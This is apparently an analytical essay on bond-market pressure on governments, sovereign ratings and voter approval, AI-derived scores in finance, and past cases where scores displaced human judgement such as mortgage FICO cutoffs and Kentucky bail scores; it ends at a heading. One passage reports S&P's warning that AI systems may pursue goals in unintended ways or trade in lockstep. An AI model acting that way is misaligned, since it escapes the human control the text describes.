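The figures for 20 August come from *Treasury yields rebound, wiping out the decline following Bessent’s intervention* (Cox, Conlon and Leask, 2026), those for 21 August from *Why the bond market is flexing its muscles* (ABC News, 2026), and the last from *U.S. debt is increasingly at the mercy of the market* (Ma, 2026). Bessent promised bigger buybacks again that Friday (Euronews, *US Treasury vows bigger buybacks after bond yields erased relief rally*, 2026). *US bond markets on edge despite bond buyback expansion* (Rao, 2026) reported that the pledge had done little to calm investors. The sums were tiny, since $4 billion is about one part in 8,000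 of the $31.5 trillion market. A JPMorgan Chase analyst quoted by Cox and colleagues thought the lasting effect might even be higher yields, because the Treasury had become less predictable.

The US government reacted within weeks to rising yields, but it changed how it managed its debt and left taxes and spending alone. Few governments with a deficit of 6.2% of GDP could do the same. Yields also rose for reasons besides the budget. ABC News reports that the war with Iran had raised oil prices and fears of inflation, and that foreign government bonds were paying more than they had for decades.

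France has less protection, because it borrows in euros, but in the autumn of 2025 its parliament went against the agencies. The prime minister, François Bayrou, wanted savings of about €44 billion, and on 8 September parliament voted him out. Fitch cut France's rating to A+ four days later. The next prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, needed Socialist votes to stay in office, so on 14 October he offered to suspend the law that was raising the pension age from 62 to 64. S&P cut France to A+ within three days, and parliament passed the suspension in December. For most of this period, France's bond spread over Germany stayed at roughly 80 basis points.

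The number of seats each party held decided the outcome here, and two downgrades didn't reverse it. A year later the spread was more than twice as wide. The suspension itself can't explain much of the widening, since Lecornu put its cost at €1.8 billion in 2027. Repeated failures to agree on savings may well have contributed.

### The case for discipline

Some commentators welcome this pressure. In *Thank the bond vigilantes*, Khanna (2026) credits these vigilantes, investors who sell a government's bonds in protest at its policies, with "doing what politicians won't". The head of the IMF, Kristalina Georgieva, had just warned that global public debt would soon exceed 100% of GDP.

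The argument starts from elected governments' tendency to put off costs. Voters enjoy a tax cut or a new benefit at once, while much of the cost falls on people who are too young to vote or not yet born. A government that expects to lose the next election has even less reason to worry about that cost. Lenders know that each government would like its successors to do the saving, so they don't believe promises to save later. They will lend at lower interest rates if something binds the government to its promise. In the earlier refinancing example, the government paid 102 instead of 115 because lenders trusted it to raise taxes in a bad year. A binding constraint can therefore help the citizens it binds as well as later generations.

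Voters can also find out from yields about costs they would otherwise not notice for years. A government's interest bill rises slowly, but American mortgage rates follow the ten-year Treasury yield almost immediately. A family looking for a house may learn of the government's borrowing through mortgage rates while the politicians responsible are still in office.

People who hold this view can point to the United States, which has had more freedom from lenders than almost any other country and now spends 3.4% of GDP on interest, more than it spends on defence. Ma reports an estimate by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget that the debt would grow by an extra $3.5 trillion over a decade if yields were about one percentage point above official forecasts. Citizens in the 2030s will have less money for their own priorities because of budgets they had no vote on.

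A useful warning has to come in time and in proportion, though, and the record on both is poor. Lenders demanded almost nothing of Greece while it could have adjusted gradually, and then demanded more than any government could deliver. Spreads fell after the ECB's promise in 2012 even though debts were still growing. In Britain, the pension funds' forced sales made the market's reaction to a bad budget worse. An American voter who saw yields rise in August 2026 could not easily tell how much of the rise came from the deficit and how much from the price of oil.

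Constraining a government can also serve partisan aims. According to Mosley's lecture, right-wing governments are more willing to borrow in foreign currency, partly because it limits what their successors can do, even though those successors may have won an election by promising something else. Many economists of different politics think governments need some restraint on borrowing, but it doesn't follow that bond traders supply the right amount.

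### Ratings as information for voters

A downgrade can hurt a government even when it leaves yields alone. Ballard-Rosa, Loeffler and colleagues, in *Sovereign Credit Ratings, Economic Information and Executive Approval*, argue that voters use ratings as a cheap guide to whether their leaders are competent. In their model, a voter's estimate of a leader's competence is

(δμ + σs + ρr) / (δ + σ + ρ)

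where μ is what voters expect of leaders in general, s is the voter's own impression and r is the rating. The weights δ, σ and ρ measure how precise each source is. If all three are equally precise, the rating gets a third of the weight. If a voter's own impression is only a quarter as precise as the other two, the rating gets four-ninths. Voters who know less about the economy should thus react more strongly.

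To test this, Ballard-Rosa and colleagues used surveys from 33 countries where the pollster Gallup happened to be interviewing people when an agency changed the country's rating. Approval of the leader was about 3 percentage points lower in the five days after a downgrade than in the five days before, and about 4 points lower when they narrowed the window to two days. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, education and urban residence. The fall was about 7 points larger among less educated people than among the rest, for whom it was too small to detect. There was also no clear effect where the exchange rate had been steady. Upgrades did little to raise approval in these surveys.

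In quarterly data from 1990 to 2021, a downgrade went with a fall of 6.6 points in net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove). A person who changes sides counts twice in that measure, so the fall corresponds to about 3.3% of people, close to the result from the surveys. The quarterly figures could reflect other bad news that came with the downgrade. The survey results are less likely to have this problem, and a check using a false downgrade date one week earlier showed no drop. But the surveys cover only a few days around the downgrade, so they can't show how long the damage lasts.

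Most people don't read Fitch's announcements, so Ballard-Rosa and colleagues think opposition politicians pass the news on to voters. When Moody's downgraded Nigeria in 2023, the opposition candidate Peter Obi called it "a wake-up call". In such cases a rating, somewhat like an unemployment figure, gives voters a reason to reject a government but leaves the decision to them. Friedman left out the voters' role when he described Moody's as a superpower.

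It also helps explain why governments fear the agencies more than borrowing costs seem to justify. Some developing countries stayed out of the G20's suspension of debt payments because they feared downgrades. Yet Lang, Mihalyi and Presbitero (2023), whom Ballard-Rosa and colleagues cite, found no evidence that the countries that joined paid more to borrow than those that did not.

How reassuring this is depends on what the rating measures. If an agency marks a government down for generous unemployment insurance, voters who see only a letter grade and a headline can hardly correct for that. The people who react most to the rating are also the least able to check it. A biased rating could therefore make a government lose votes over a policy that most of its citizens want, although they could still overrule the agency if someone explained the bias to them.

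### When discretion shrinks

A government's freedom under market pressure depends most on its currency and its central bank's support. The two have to be considered together, because a central bank that can create money may still refuse to do so or may set limits. The ECB attached conditions to its 2012 promise, and the Bank of England limited its purchases to 13 working days and kept to that deadline. According to Cox, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh prefers to let the open market set rates. This may be one reason Bessent had to rely on buybacks.

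The level of debt determines how much a rise in yields costs and, in models of self-fulfilling default, whether pessimism alone can cause a crisis. The debt's maturity, the time until the bonds fall due, determines how quickly the cost arrives. For a government that owes 100% of GDP, a rise of one percentage point costs 0.125% of GDP in the first year if it refinances an eighth of its debt each year, and 0.33% if it refinances a third. The United States has been moving towards short-term debt under both Joe Biden and Trump, and the buybacks continue that shift. This avoids the high yields on long-term bonds for now, but the government's interest costs will rise sooner if yields stay high.

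Long maturities did not protect Truss and Kwarteng, however. Britain had some of the longest-dated government debt of any rich country, and its interest bill had barely begun to rise when they gave way. The trouble came from the pension funds that held the bonds and had to sell as prices fell. Foreign central banks are more patient owners, but Ma reports that hedge funds, which react faster to prices, have been replacing them in the Treasury market.

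In 2016, Portugal faced almost every condition that limits a government's freedom under market pressure. It borrowed in euros, owed about 130% of GDP, and could count on the ECB to buy its bonds only as long as DBRS did not downgrade it. The United States in 2026 still has its own currency and ratings far above any threshold that would make investors sell, but it owes more than it used to, has to refinance sooner, and depends more on lenders who may stop lending.

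## Where do AI-derived scores already influence lending and investment?

Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to ECB research summarised in November in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Little of this concerns governments, since credit scoring usually means deciding whether a household or a company gets a loan. Many other uses are more routine. When S&P surveyed about 179 financial firms in June 2026, some 84% said they used AI in support functions and automation, but under a third used it to develop new products and services. These figures come from *Банки-лидеры и аутсайдеры по ИИ* (2026), the Russian news agency Prime's summary of a Bloomberg report.

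Some AI-derived scores rate a borrower, such as a government. Others rate a decision, such as a central bank's statement or a company's proposal to its shareholders. Rating agencies have also begun to judge how well banks and insurers use AI. People still make these judgements, so they are not strictly AI-derived scores, but they can influence how much work a company hands over to machines.

### Scores of governments

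GeoQuant sells machine-made estimates of political risk. Its owner is Fitch Solutions, a sister company of the rating agency Fitch. In July 2023 the American bank State Street, which services $37.6 trillion of investors' assets, agreed to offer the estimates to its clients. At the time, the estimates covered more than 40 political risks in 127 countries, according to *State Street to Provide GeoQuant Risk Indicators* (Lambert, 2023). Machine-learning algorithms updated them hourly from data and local media in several languages, and political scientists vetted them daily.

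If GeoQuant estimates each risk separately for each country, it maintains about 5,000 figures, and hourly updates produce about 120,000 readings a day. The experts can't study them all, so presumably they look at the ones that seem odd. A rating committee, by contrast, normally reviews a government a few times a year.

Investors can feed GeoQuant's scores into their own risk models. But there is no public evidence that a change in a score moves a government's bond yield, and no regulator or central bank is known to have written the scores into its rules. A finance minister can ignore them with no measurable consequence. Bruegel found little agreement among political-risk scores, which also makes it unlikely that lenders would all follow GeoQuant's.

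News coverage can also give an early sign of default risk. *Hot off the Press* (Dim, Koerner and colleagues, 2022), a European Investment Bank working paper, built an index of sovereign default risk from 10 million news articles on more than 100 countries. The index moved with the price of default insurance and predicted rating downgrades. When a country's index jumped, its share prices fell that week and recovered the next, which suggests that investors overreacted to the news. Because they were reacting to events and headlines rather than to the index, the study shows what such a score can pick up, but not that it influences investors.

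A model that predicts downgrades could affect borrowing costs even if no rule mentions it. Suppose a government's bond would fall from 100 to 95 if an agency cut it to speculative grade, because some funds would then have to sell. If a trusted model's estimate of the chance of a cut rises from 10% to 40%, investors' expected loss rises from 0.5 to 2, so the price drops by about 1.5 before the agency acts. Portuguese yields moved on hints about DBRS's decision in 2016 for much the same reason, but nobody has shown that an AI-derived score has affected a government's borrowing costs this way.

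### Does a machine set any official rating?

Based on what the large rating agencies have disclosed, AI does not set their sovereign ratings. Moody's uses generative AI in its credit analysis, and S&P and Fitch have added AI assistants, Credit Companion and Fitch Genie, to their research platforms. The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* reports that the agencies have publicly focused on using these tools for research and analysis rather than to generate ratings.

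Rating agencies used statistical models well before this, including the one whose results Fitch's committee adjusts. An AI assistant that drafts the analysis could influence the committee more than a model that supplies a number, since it would also supply the reasons. The agencies have published little that would show whether this is happening. One sign would be that Fitch's committee departed from its model's result less often over the years, though that could also mean the model had improved.

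Some investors want the agencies to go further. Deepak Khurana, a product manager at JPMorgan, argued that the agencies' ratings rely on stale data and opaque methods, and that AI could update them more often. Market sources told The DESK they found AI-generated ratings more appealing than traditional ones. The agencies' share prices fell sharply in the week Anthropic, an AI company, released new analytics tools.

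European law gives the agencies some protection from such competitors. The EU's regulation on credit rating agencies requires each rating to name the lead analyst and the person chiefly responsible for approving it. It also distinguishes a credit rating from a credit score, which comes from a statistical model alone, without substantial input from an analyst. A purely machine-made assessment of France would therefore not count where a rule requires a credit rating. The EU's AI Act adds little protection, because its strict requirements for credit scoring cover systems that assess people, not governments.

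These rules preserve human discretion formally by requiring a person to sign, but they don't limit how much of the analysis a machine may do first. An analyst who approves whatever the software proposes would satisfy the naming requirement as well as one who starts from scratch.

### Scores of what central banks and companies decide

Central banks' choice of words moves markets, so traders have long tried to measure it. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan economists had used a model based on ChatGPT to score 25 years of Federal Reserve statements and speeches by how strongly they favoured higher interest rates. When the score rose 10 points between two meetings, the chance of a quarter-point rate increase at the next one tended to rise by about 10 percentage points. ECB researchers have compared older methods, which count positive and negative words, with newer language models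 on every issue of the bank's own *Financial Stability Review* from 2004 to 2025. The newer models were better at isolating explicit statements of risk, according to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* (2026).

JPMorgan's score helps traders guess what the Federal Reserve will do next. It does not make one decision more expensive for the Federal Reserve than another, and the Federal Reserve does not need lenders' approval the way a finance ministry does. Any investor can also ask a language model what a draft budget means for a country's bonds, but lenders cannot coordinate on the answer unless it reaches them too.

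There is some evidence that people change what they write when machines read it. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied the annual and quarterly reports of American companies. After researchers published a widely used list of negative financial words in 2011, companies whose reports machines downloaded most often began to avoid those words. These companies adapted their language to a word list, but that doesn't establish whether they also ran their businesses differently.

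### JPMorgan's votes

AI has already taken over shareholder voting work that used to go to outside advisers. A large investor owns shares in thousands of companies, which hold votes every year to elect directors and usually to approve executives' pay. Many investors have relied on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. The two main ones are ISS and Glass Lewis.

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages about $4 trillion, disclosed that it would stop using proxy advisers' recommendations and data for American companies. The law firm Paul, Weiss called it the first large asset manager to do so. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ would take over, analysing more than 3,000 annual meetings and giving recommendations to portfolio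 managers.

These reports are broadly right but overstate how complete the change is. Paul, Weiss wrote that JPMorgan would use AI to "make voting decisions", but according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), people make them. For American companies, they may review only internal research. They can depart from JPMorgan's standard positions when a company's circumstances call for it, and two portfolio managers may vote opposite ways on the same proposal. Outside firms still administer all the votes, and JPMorgan leaves some decisions to them, for example when it has a conflict of interest.

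The guidelines describe the voting process without mentioning AI or Proxy IQ, so they do not show how often portfolio managers follow its recommendations. At ten items per meeting, the 3,000 meetings would require 30,000 decisions a year, many of them in the same few weeks of spring. Staff could hardly consider each one carefully, but that was also true when ISS supplied the advice. A count of how often they reject Proxy IQ's recommendations would be the best evidence of how much they still decide.

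Politics probably influenced the timing as much as technology did. A presidential order in December 2025 had called for closer scrutiny of proxy advisers, and several Republican-led states were suing them or passing laws against them. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo also dropped its outside advisers, but replaced them with its own version of a system from the technology firm Broadridge. Glass Lewis plans to abandon its standard voting policy in 2027 and offer clients several to choose from.

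Company directors have a harder time meeting the expectations of JPMorgan's internal AI system, Proxy IQ, than those of a proxy adviser. They could read ISS's policy and design an executive's pay to fit it. They can also read JPMorgan's guidelines, but Proxy IQ's recommendations are private, and the next investor may use a different system. Crozier and colleagues expect votes to become less predictable as the standard recommendations lose influence. Here AI seems to be weakening the influence of a common score, at least as long as investors' systems don't all give the same advice.

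Boards could already go against the old score at fairly little risk. Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) found that ISS recommended votes against 12.1% of executive pay plans in the first half of 2026, while shareholders rejected only 0.9% of all plans. Shareholders therefore rejected at most about one in 13 of the plans ISS opposed. ISS's recommendations still mattered, since Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that voting results differed sharply depending on what ISS had recommended. A board that went against ISS could expect an embarrassing vote, but its plan would usually pass.

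### Ratings that take AI use into account

Laws and contracts already give credit ratings a force that AI-derived scores lack. If rating agencies start to rate banks and insurers partly on their use of AI, that judgement will automatically affect borrowing costs through those laws and contracts. So far the agencies have mostly announced that they intend to do this.

In a report from late 2025, S&P Global wrote that AI had not yet affected banks' credit quality. It expected the gap between banks that lead in AI and those that lag to widen over the following three to five years and eventually to affect its assessments. The report was not a rating action, and no rating committee had discussed it. In the September 2026 report that Prime relayed, S&P still described the effect as something to come over the next few years.

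A bank's management could reasonably conclude from S&P's analysis that it should spend more on AI. S&P modelled four levels of spending for the 200 largest banks it rates:

| AI spending, as a share of a bank's costs other than interest | Expected efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| up to 1.5% | limited |
| 1.5% to 2.5% | 5% to 15% |
| 2.5% to 3.5% | 15% to 25% |
| over 3.5% | some further gain, with diminishing returns |

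Profitability improved substantially only at high levels of spending. But the advice against half-hearted investment comes largely from S&P's assumption that returns follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The firms themselves expect smaller gains. In the June 2026 survey, they forecast cost savings from AI of up to 4% in 2026 and 6% to 8% by 2028, though the figures are not strictly comparable because S&P's gains also include extra revenue and better control of risk.

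The same agency, S&P Global, warns banks against letting AI run unsupervised. It cites the risks of systems pursuing goals in ways people did not intend, agents all trading in the same direction, and models making decisions nobody can explain. It suggests hard limits on transactions, mandatory human approval at certain points, and automatic shutdowns. Only about half of financial firms had tools for governing AI.

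Morningstar DBRS, the renamed agency on whose rating Portugal once depended, takes a similar view of insurers. It now treats AI governance as their central credit issue, according to *AI laggards face higher costs, slower claims* (Bolivar, 2026). *Morningstar DBRS Links AI Failures to Credit Ratings* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agency asks whether an insurer's controls are keeping pace with its use of AI, rather than whether it has adopted AI. Weak oversight could raise an insurer's costs and weaken its competitive position. As a reason for concern, Mills cites a European study of 12.4 million insurance observations in which AI models overcharged the poorest customers by 5.8% for life insurance and 7.2% for health insurance.

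An insurer can thus lose credit for using too little AI and for supervising it too loosely. It can meet both demands by automating most claims and having people check the difficult ones. An agency can see an insurer's costs in its accounts and confirm that an oversight committee exists, but it will find it much harder to tell whether the committee ever overrules the software. A company that wants to satisfy the agency cheaply might therefore automate the work and keep the committee for show.

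Fitch has tested a different risk: that AI could undermine a company's business whether or not the company uses it well. *AI poses moderate disruption risk to wealth managers and retail banks* (Randall, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Fitch gave retail banks and private wealth managers a score of 40, which signals a possible one-notch downgrade in an adverse scenario. Beinsure's *AI Could Trigger Rating Downgrades in High-Risk Sectors, Insurance Insulated* (2026), which appears to describe the same test, reports that 86% of the sub-sectors faced little or no effect on ratings.

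No rating agency is known to have changed a bank's or insurer's rating mainly because of how it uses AI, so nobody can yet say how many basis points an agency's view of a company's AI use adds to its borrowing costs. Companies are adopting AI anyway. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reports a Moody's study which found that about two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers have AI in their core operations, yet most don't consistently track what they earn from it. Fear of falling behind competitors would explain this adoption at least as well as fear of the rating agencies.

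Shareholders have pushed harder than any agency for companies to use AI. In 2026 the hedge fund Irenic urged the social media company Snap to use AI faster to cut costs, and in April Snap announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. Another fund, Starboard, made a similar demand of TripAdvisor and won four of the ten seats on its board. Both funds relied on their shares and an argument about costs, and neither needed a score. Westcott, who describes both campaigns, also reports that a proposal for more board oversight of AI at Alphabet, Google's parent company, got 3.7% of the vote. Alphabet's founders hold about half the votes, so support among other shareholders was higher, but still low.

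### How accurate are the machines?

Lenders will act on the information in an AI-derived score only if they expect it to be right. Two years ago there was good reason to doubt that it would be. Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren (2024), in *Traditional Methods Outperform Generative LLMs at Forecasting Credit Ratings*, tested how well language models forecast companies' ratings. The models handled text well but did worse than an older machine-learning method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The older method used company accounts, economic data and numerical summaries of the text.

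Language models have improved a lot since then, at least in general forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks people and AI systems the same questions about future events. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, a statistical tie. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before.

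In bond markets, other kinds of machine learning can anticipate rating agencies' decisions. The DESK describes a June 2025 study by academics at Harvard, Chicago, New York University and Princeton, in which a model detected signs of downgrades in investors' bond holdings. The model also explained differences in spreads between bonds better than traditional risk measures did. It used the holdings of professional investors, who had presumably noticed the trouble already. Its success therefore shows that those holdings contain information that ratings lack, but not that a machine can judge a borrower without relying on those investors.

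Forecasting ratings is also easier than forecasting defaults. The best models that Afonso and colleagues trained reproduced past ratings almost perfectly, but a model can do that and still repeat every mistake the agencies made. Defaults are too rare to show quickly whether a model can predict them, whereas a forecasting contest can include hundreds of questions over a few months and be scored soon afterwards. An AI system could build a record on more frequent events, such as missed deficit targets, and lenders might reasonably take that as a sign of skill.

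The contests also don't capture a sovereign score's power to affect the outcome it predicts. A bot's forecast on Metaculus almost never affects the event, but its forecast of a sovereign default could be self-fulfilling if lenders used it to set their prices.

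## When has a score replaced human judgement before?

No AI-derived score is yet known to have changed what a government pays to borrow, so the best evidence on whether scores displace judgement comes from fields where people have worked with scores for years. One hypothesis is that people give up their discretion when someone who controls their money or legal liability penalises them for departing from a score, and otherwise keep it. American mortgage lending, the best-documented case, mostly fits this hypothesis, although lenders also stopped using their judgement where nobody would have penalised them for using it.

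### How mortgage lenders came to need a score

American mortgage lenders sell many of their loans instead of waiting up to 30 years for repayment. The main buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that Congress created to keep money flowing into housing. They and other buyers package loans into bonds for investors, a process called securitisation. Until the mid-1990s, a lender's staff usually decided on a loan by reading the applicant's records and applying the buyers' written guidelines.

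Fair Isaac's FICO score condenses a person's credit history into one number, leaving out income and savings. It ranks people by how likely they are to miss a payment or have a worse credit problem in the next two years, and nearly everyone scores between 500 and 800. Credit card and car lenders had long used such scores when Freddie Mac asked mortgage lenders to adopt them in July 1995, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*.

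Freddie Mac wanted lenders to use an applicant's credit score to decide how carefully to review the application. Above 660, the lender had to do only a basic review. Between 620 and 660, it had to examine the whole credit history. Below 620, it had to be "cautious" and treat the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. *Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) traces the industry's cutoffs to guidelines like these.

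Fannie Mae soon followed. It had found that borrowers scoring 620 or less were a small minority but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. It also had to worry that if only Freddie Mac checked scores, lenders could sell their worst loans to Fannie Mae. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* reported that Fannie Mae's letter to lenders warned them not to do this, and concluded that lenders no longer had "any genuine alternatives" to scoring.

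Lenders' contracts required them to follow the guidelines. Bubb and Kaufman explain that a lender that ignored the guidelines risked being sued or losing its main customer. Fannie Mae promised not to make lenders buy back existing loans that failed the new standard. For later loans, it waited only until lenders had had time to adapt before using scores in its reviews.

Software then spread the cutoffs. Both companies gave lenders programs that combined the FICO score with facts such as the applicant's debts and the size of the loan. If the program accepted an applicant, the lender usually approved the loan without further checks. If it referred the applicant for manual review, an employee could collect more documents, ask about a recent loss of income and perhaps hold an interview. An applicant scoring 620 was noticeably more likely to be accepted than a similar one scoring 619. Freddie Mac's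 program handled 40,000 loans in 1995 and, within a decade, 40,000 applications a day, according to *Automated Underwriting*, a paper from Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies.

Formally, lenders kept their discretion. The programs never rejected anyone, and Fannie Mae had no minimum score until 2008, so a lender could approve a borrower with a score of 590 and still sell the loan. Supporters of scoring also had good arguments. Ann Schnare, a Freddie Mac executive, told American Banker that scoring made decisions cheaper and more consistent, and that the company's program predicted repayment equally well for black, Hispanic and white borrowers. *Automated Underwriting* found evidence that such programs widened access to credit for people on low and moderate incomes. Lenders had probably made bad use of some of the discretion they lost.

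### Why lenders stopped looking

Bubb and Kaufman use a simple model to explain why a lender would investigate some applicants and not others. Let x be the share of applicants with a given score who would repay, c the cost of a closer look as a fraction of the loan, and s the chance that it exposes someone who would default. A defaulter repays nothing. A closer look then saves (1 − x)s on average, so it's worthwhile only if

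x < 1 − c/s.

Suppose investigating an applicant costs a lender 1% of the loan and exposes a fifth of future defaulters. The lender then investigates only applicants whose chance of default is above 5%. Among those just above the cutoff, it turns away the defaulters it finds, and about 4% of its loans default. It doesn't investigate applicants just below the cutoff, and 5% of their loans default. Loans to applicants with slightly better scores therefore default more often.

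In this model, interviewing an applicant with a score of 640 costs a lender more than it saves, though nobody punishes the lender for doing it. A score can thus displace judgement by making judgement look like an avoidable expense, which the hypothesis about penalties leaves out.

In the best-known study of the cutoff, *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2007), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues instead blame the sale of loans. They examined more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold to investors, and compared borrowers just above 620 with nearly identical borrowers just below it. Among loans made with little or no proof of income, there were on average about 110% more just above the cutoff than just below it. Interest rates and loan sizes relative to house values were similar on both sides, but loans just above the cutoff defaulted more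 often within two years, by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point against an average of 5%.

Keys and colleagues argue that investors preferred loans above 620, so lenders expected to sell these and had less reason to check what the score left out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Loans with full proof of income support this account. Their cutoff was 600, and there were about twice as many loans just above it as just below, but default rates did not differ significantly. The documents already covered much of what a lender might have asked about, so skipping the questions did less harm.

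Bubb and Kaufman object that lenders changed their behaviour at 620 because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to. In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011), they used data that included loans the lenders kept. Defaults jumped at 620 in several groups of loans even though the share that lenders sold did not. The cutoff also kept growing until at least 2010, two years after the private market for these loans collapsed.

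*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) also included loans that lenders had kept, and still found that selling loans affected screening in the subprime market for loans with little documentation. But the size of the effect is hard to believe, because in data from one lender that Keys and colleagues had analysed earlier, the share of loans sold rose by only 1.7 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from over 90%, while defaults rose by 10 points, from about 12%. The guidelines and software seem to explain the jump in defaults better, although selling loans may still have made lenders less careful overall. Under either explanation, lenders looked less closely at applicants who scored above a threshold that the buyers of their loans had chosen.

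### When the models failed

The loss of human judgement can also make the statistical models that replace it less accurate. Suppose 100 loan applicants have the same score and ten would default. Loan officers interview everyone and turn away five of those ten, so five of the 95 loans default, or 5.3%. A model trained on these loans will predict a 5.3% default rate for that score, which is accurate only while the interviews continue. If the lender trusts the model and stops interviewing, it makes all 100 loans and 10% default, because no one turns away the risky applicants the score misses.

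As subprime lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they apparently took less account of anything they knew about a borrower beyond the FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) found that the share of loans sold rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Over the same period, the share of the variation in interest rates explained by those two measures rose from about 3% to almost 50%. The scores might also have become more accurate, but that would not explain why predictions of default got worse.

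To test those predictions, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, but the model had predicted less than half that rate. Its errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and little money of their own in the house, for whom a loan officer's enquiries should have mattered most. When they tested a similar model on loans from 1999 and 2000, before sales of loans to investors grew rapidly, its average error was close to zero.

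Falling house prices explain much of the model's error on later loans, but not its error on the 2004 loans, because prices were still rising over the following two years. For loans made in 2006, the model's predictions were too low by 25.5 percentage points on average. Refitting it with data up to 2005 reduced the error to 15.1 points. Adding actual house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known, reduced it to 6.1. Default models have also failed in a period when private firms hardly packaged any mortgages, so lost judgement is at most part of the explanation.

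### Rankings of law schools and countries

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools but gives them no money and has no authority over them. Educators mostly dislike its methods. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes how they follow the rankings closely anyway, because a fall affects applications, employers' interest and former students' opinions. A dean who ignored the ranking would still face many small penalties from the applicants, employers and former students who read it.

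For a later book, Espeland and Sauder drew on more than 200 interviews about how law schools responded. Applicants' scores on the standard admission test counted for 12.5% of a school's rank and probably influenced its reputation among other schools, which counted for another 25%. According to Higher Ed Dive, schools prioritised these scores over everything else in an application. They also gave more financial aid to high scorers regardless of need, which favoured wealthier white and Asian applicants. The book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, says admissions officers felt pressure to choose high scorers over applicants with lower scores but otherwise better credentials.

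Because rank is relative, most of this spending achieves little for the schools as a group. If every school raises its typical test score by one point, no school moves up. Henderson and Morriss, in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, compare the competition to an arms race and argue that it drives up tuition. Schools also find it difficult to leave the rankings. Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data to the magazine in November 2022, and dozens of other law schools followed. The magazine changed its formula but kept ranking them from public information.

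Governments have tried to improve a ranking in much the same way. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report scored up to 190 countries on how easy their rules made it to start a company, get a building permit or enforce a contract. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in about five years. The Bank measured India's rules only in Delhi and Mumbai, so changes there could improve the ranking without helping businesses elsewhere.

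Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that governments changed their business rules in response to being ranked, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do it. Indian politicians believed that a better rank would attract investors and impress voters. A few governments had money directly at stake, because an American aid agency used some of the data to decide who qualified for grants. For most, the pressure came from prestige and from beliefs about what a low rank would do.

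Governments could also change the rules more easily than they could change what officials did. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) compared *Doing Business* figures with company surveys and found that the official time needed for a permit was a poor predictor of how long companies actually waited. The ranking therefore constrained what governments wrote into law more than how they treated businesses.

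The people who produced the ranking also came under pressure. The World Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. Investigators it had hired reported that staff, under pressure from the Bank's leadership, had changed China's data so that the country ranked 78th instead of 85th.

Once machines were reading their filings, companies made an even more superficial change by avoiding negative words. Cao and colleagues compared words on the new financial list with words that only an older, general-purpose dictionary classed as negative. Companies with many machine readers used fewer words from the new list but not fewer of the others, which suggests that they were writing for the software rather than just being more positive. They expected trading programs to react badly to certain words, and they could avoid that reaction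 by rephrasing a sentence.

### Judges who overruled the score

In Kentucky, judges had to consider a score but kept their discretion. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether to require bail money. A 2011 state law made judges consider a statistical score of the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit another crime. For people with low or moderate scores, the default became release without bail money. A judge who disagreed could depart from the default by giving a reason, which could be very short.

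*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. The state's risk assessment law at first changed how judges set bail, but it led to only a small increase in the number of people released before trial, and that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges overruled the recommendation to release people without money bail more often than they followed it.

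This fits the hypothesis, because no one cut a judge's pay or sued over an override. But judges in Kentucky are elected, so they risked public anger if someone they released committed a violent crime. Few people would ever hear about a harmless defendant who stayed in jail. The recommendations were mostly lenient, so ignoring them was often safer for a judge's career.

Albright's later research on Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, supports this reading. Judges made substantially more lenient decisions in borderline cases when the score came with an explicit recommendation to be lenient. Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation, part of the blame for a bad outcome falls on the algorithm. A judge can thus move towards a score to reduce the blame for a mistake, even if there is no penalty for departing from the score.

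Letting judges keep their discretion did not always help defendants. Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges were more likely to overrule the lenient default for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

### Doctors and juries

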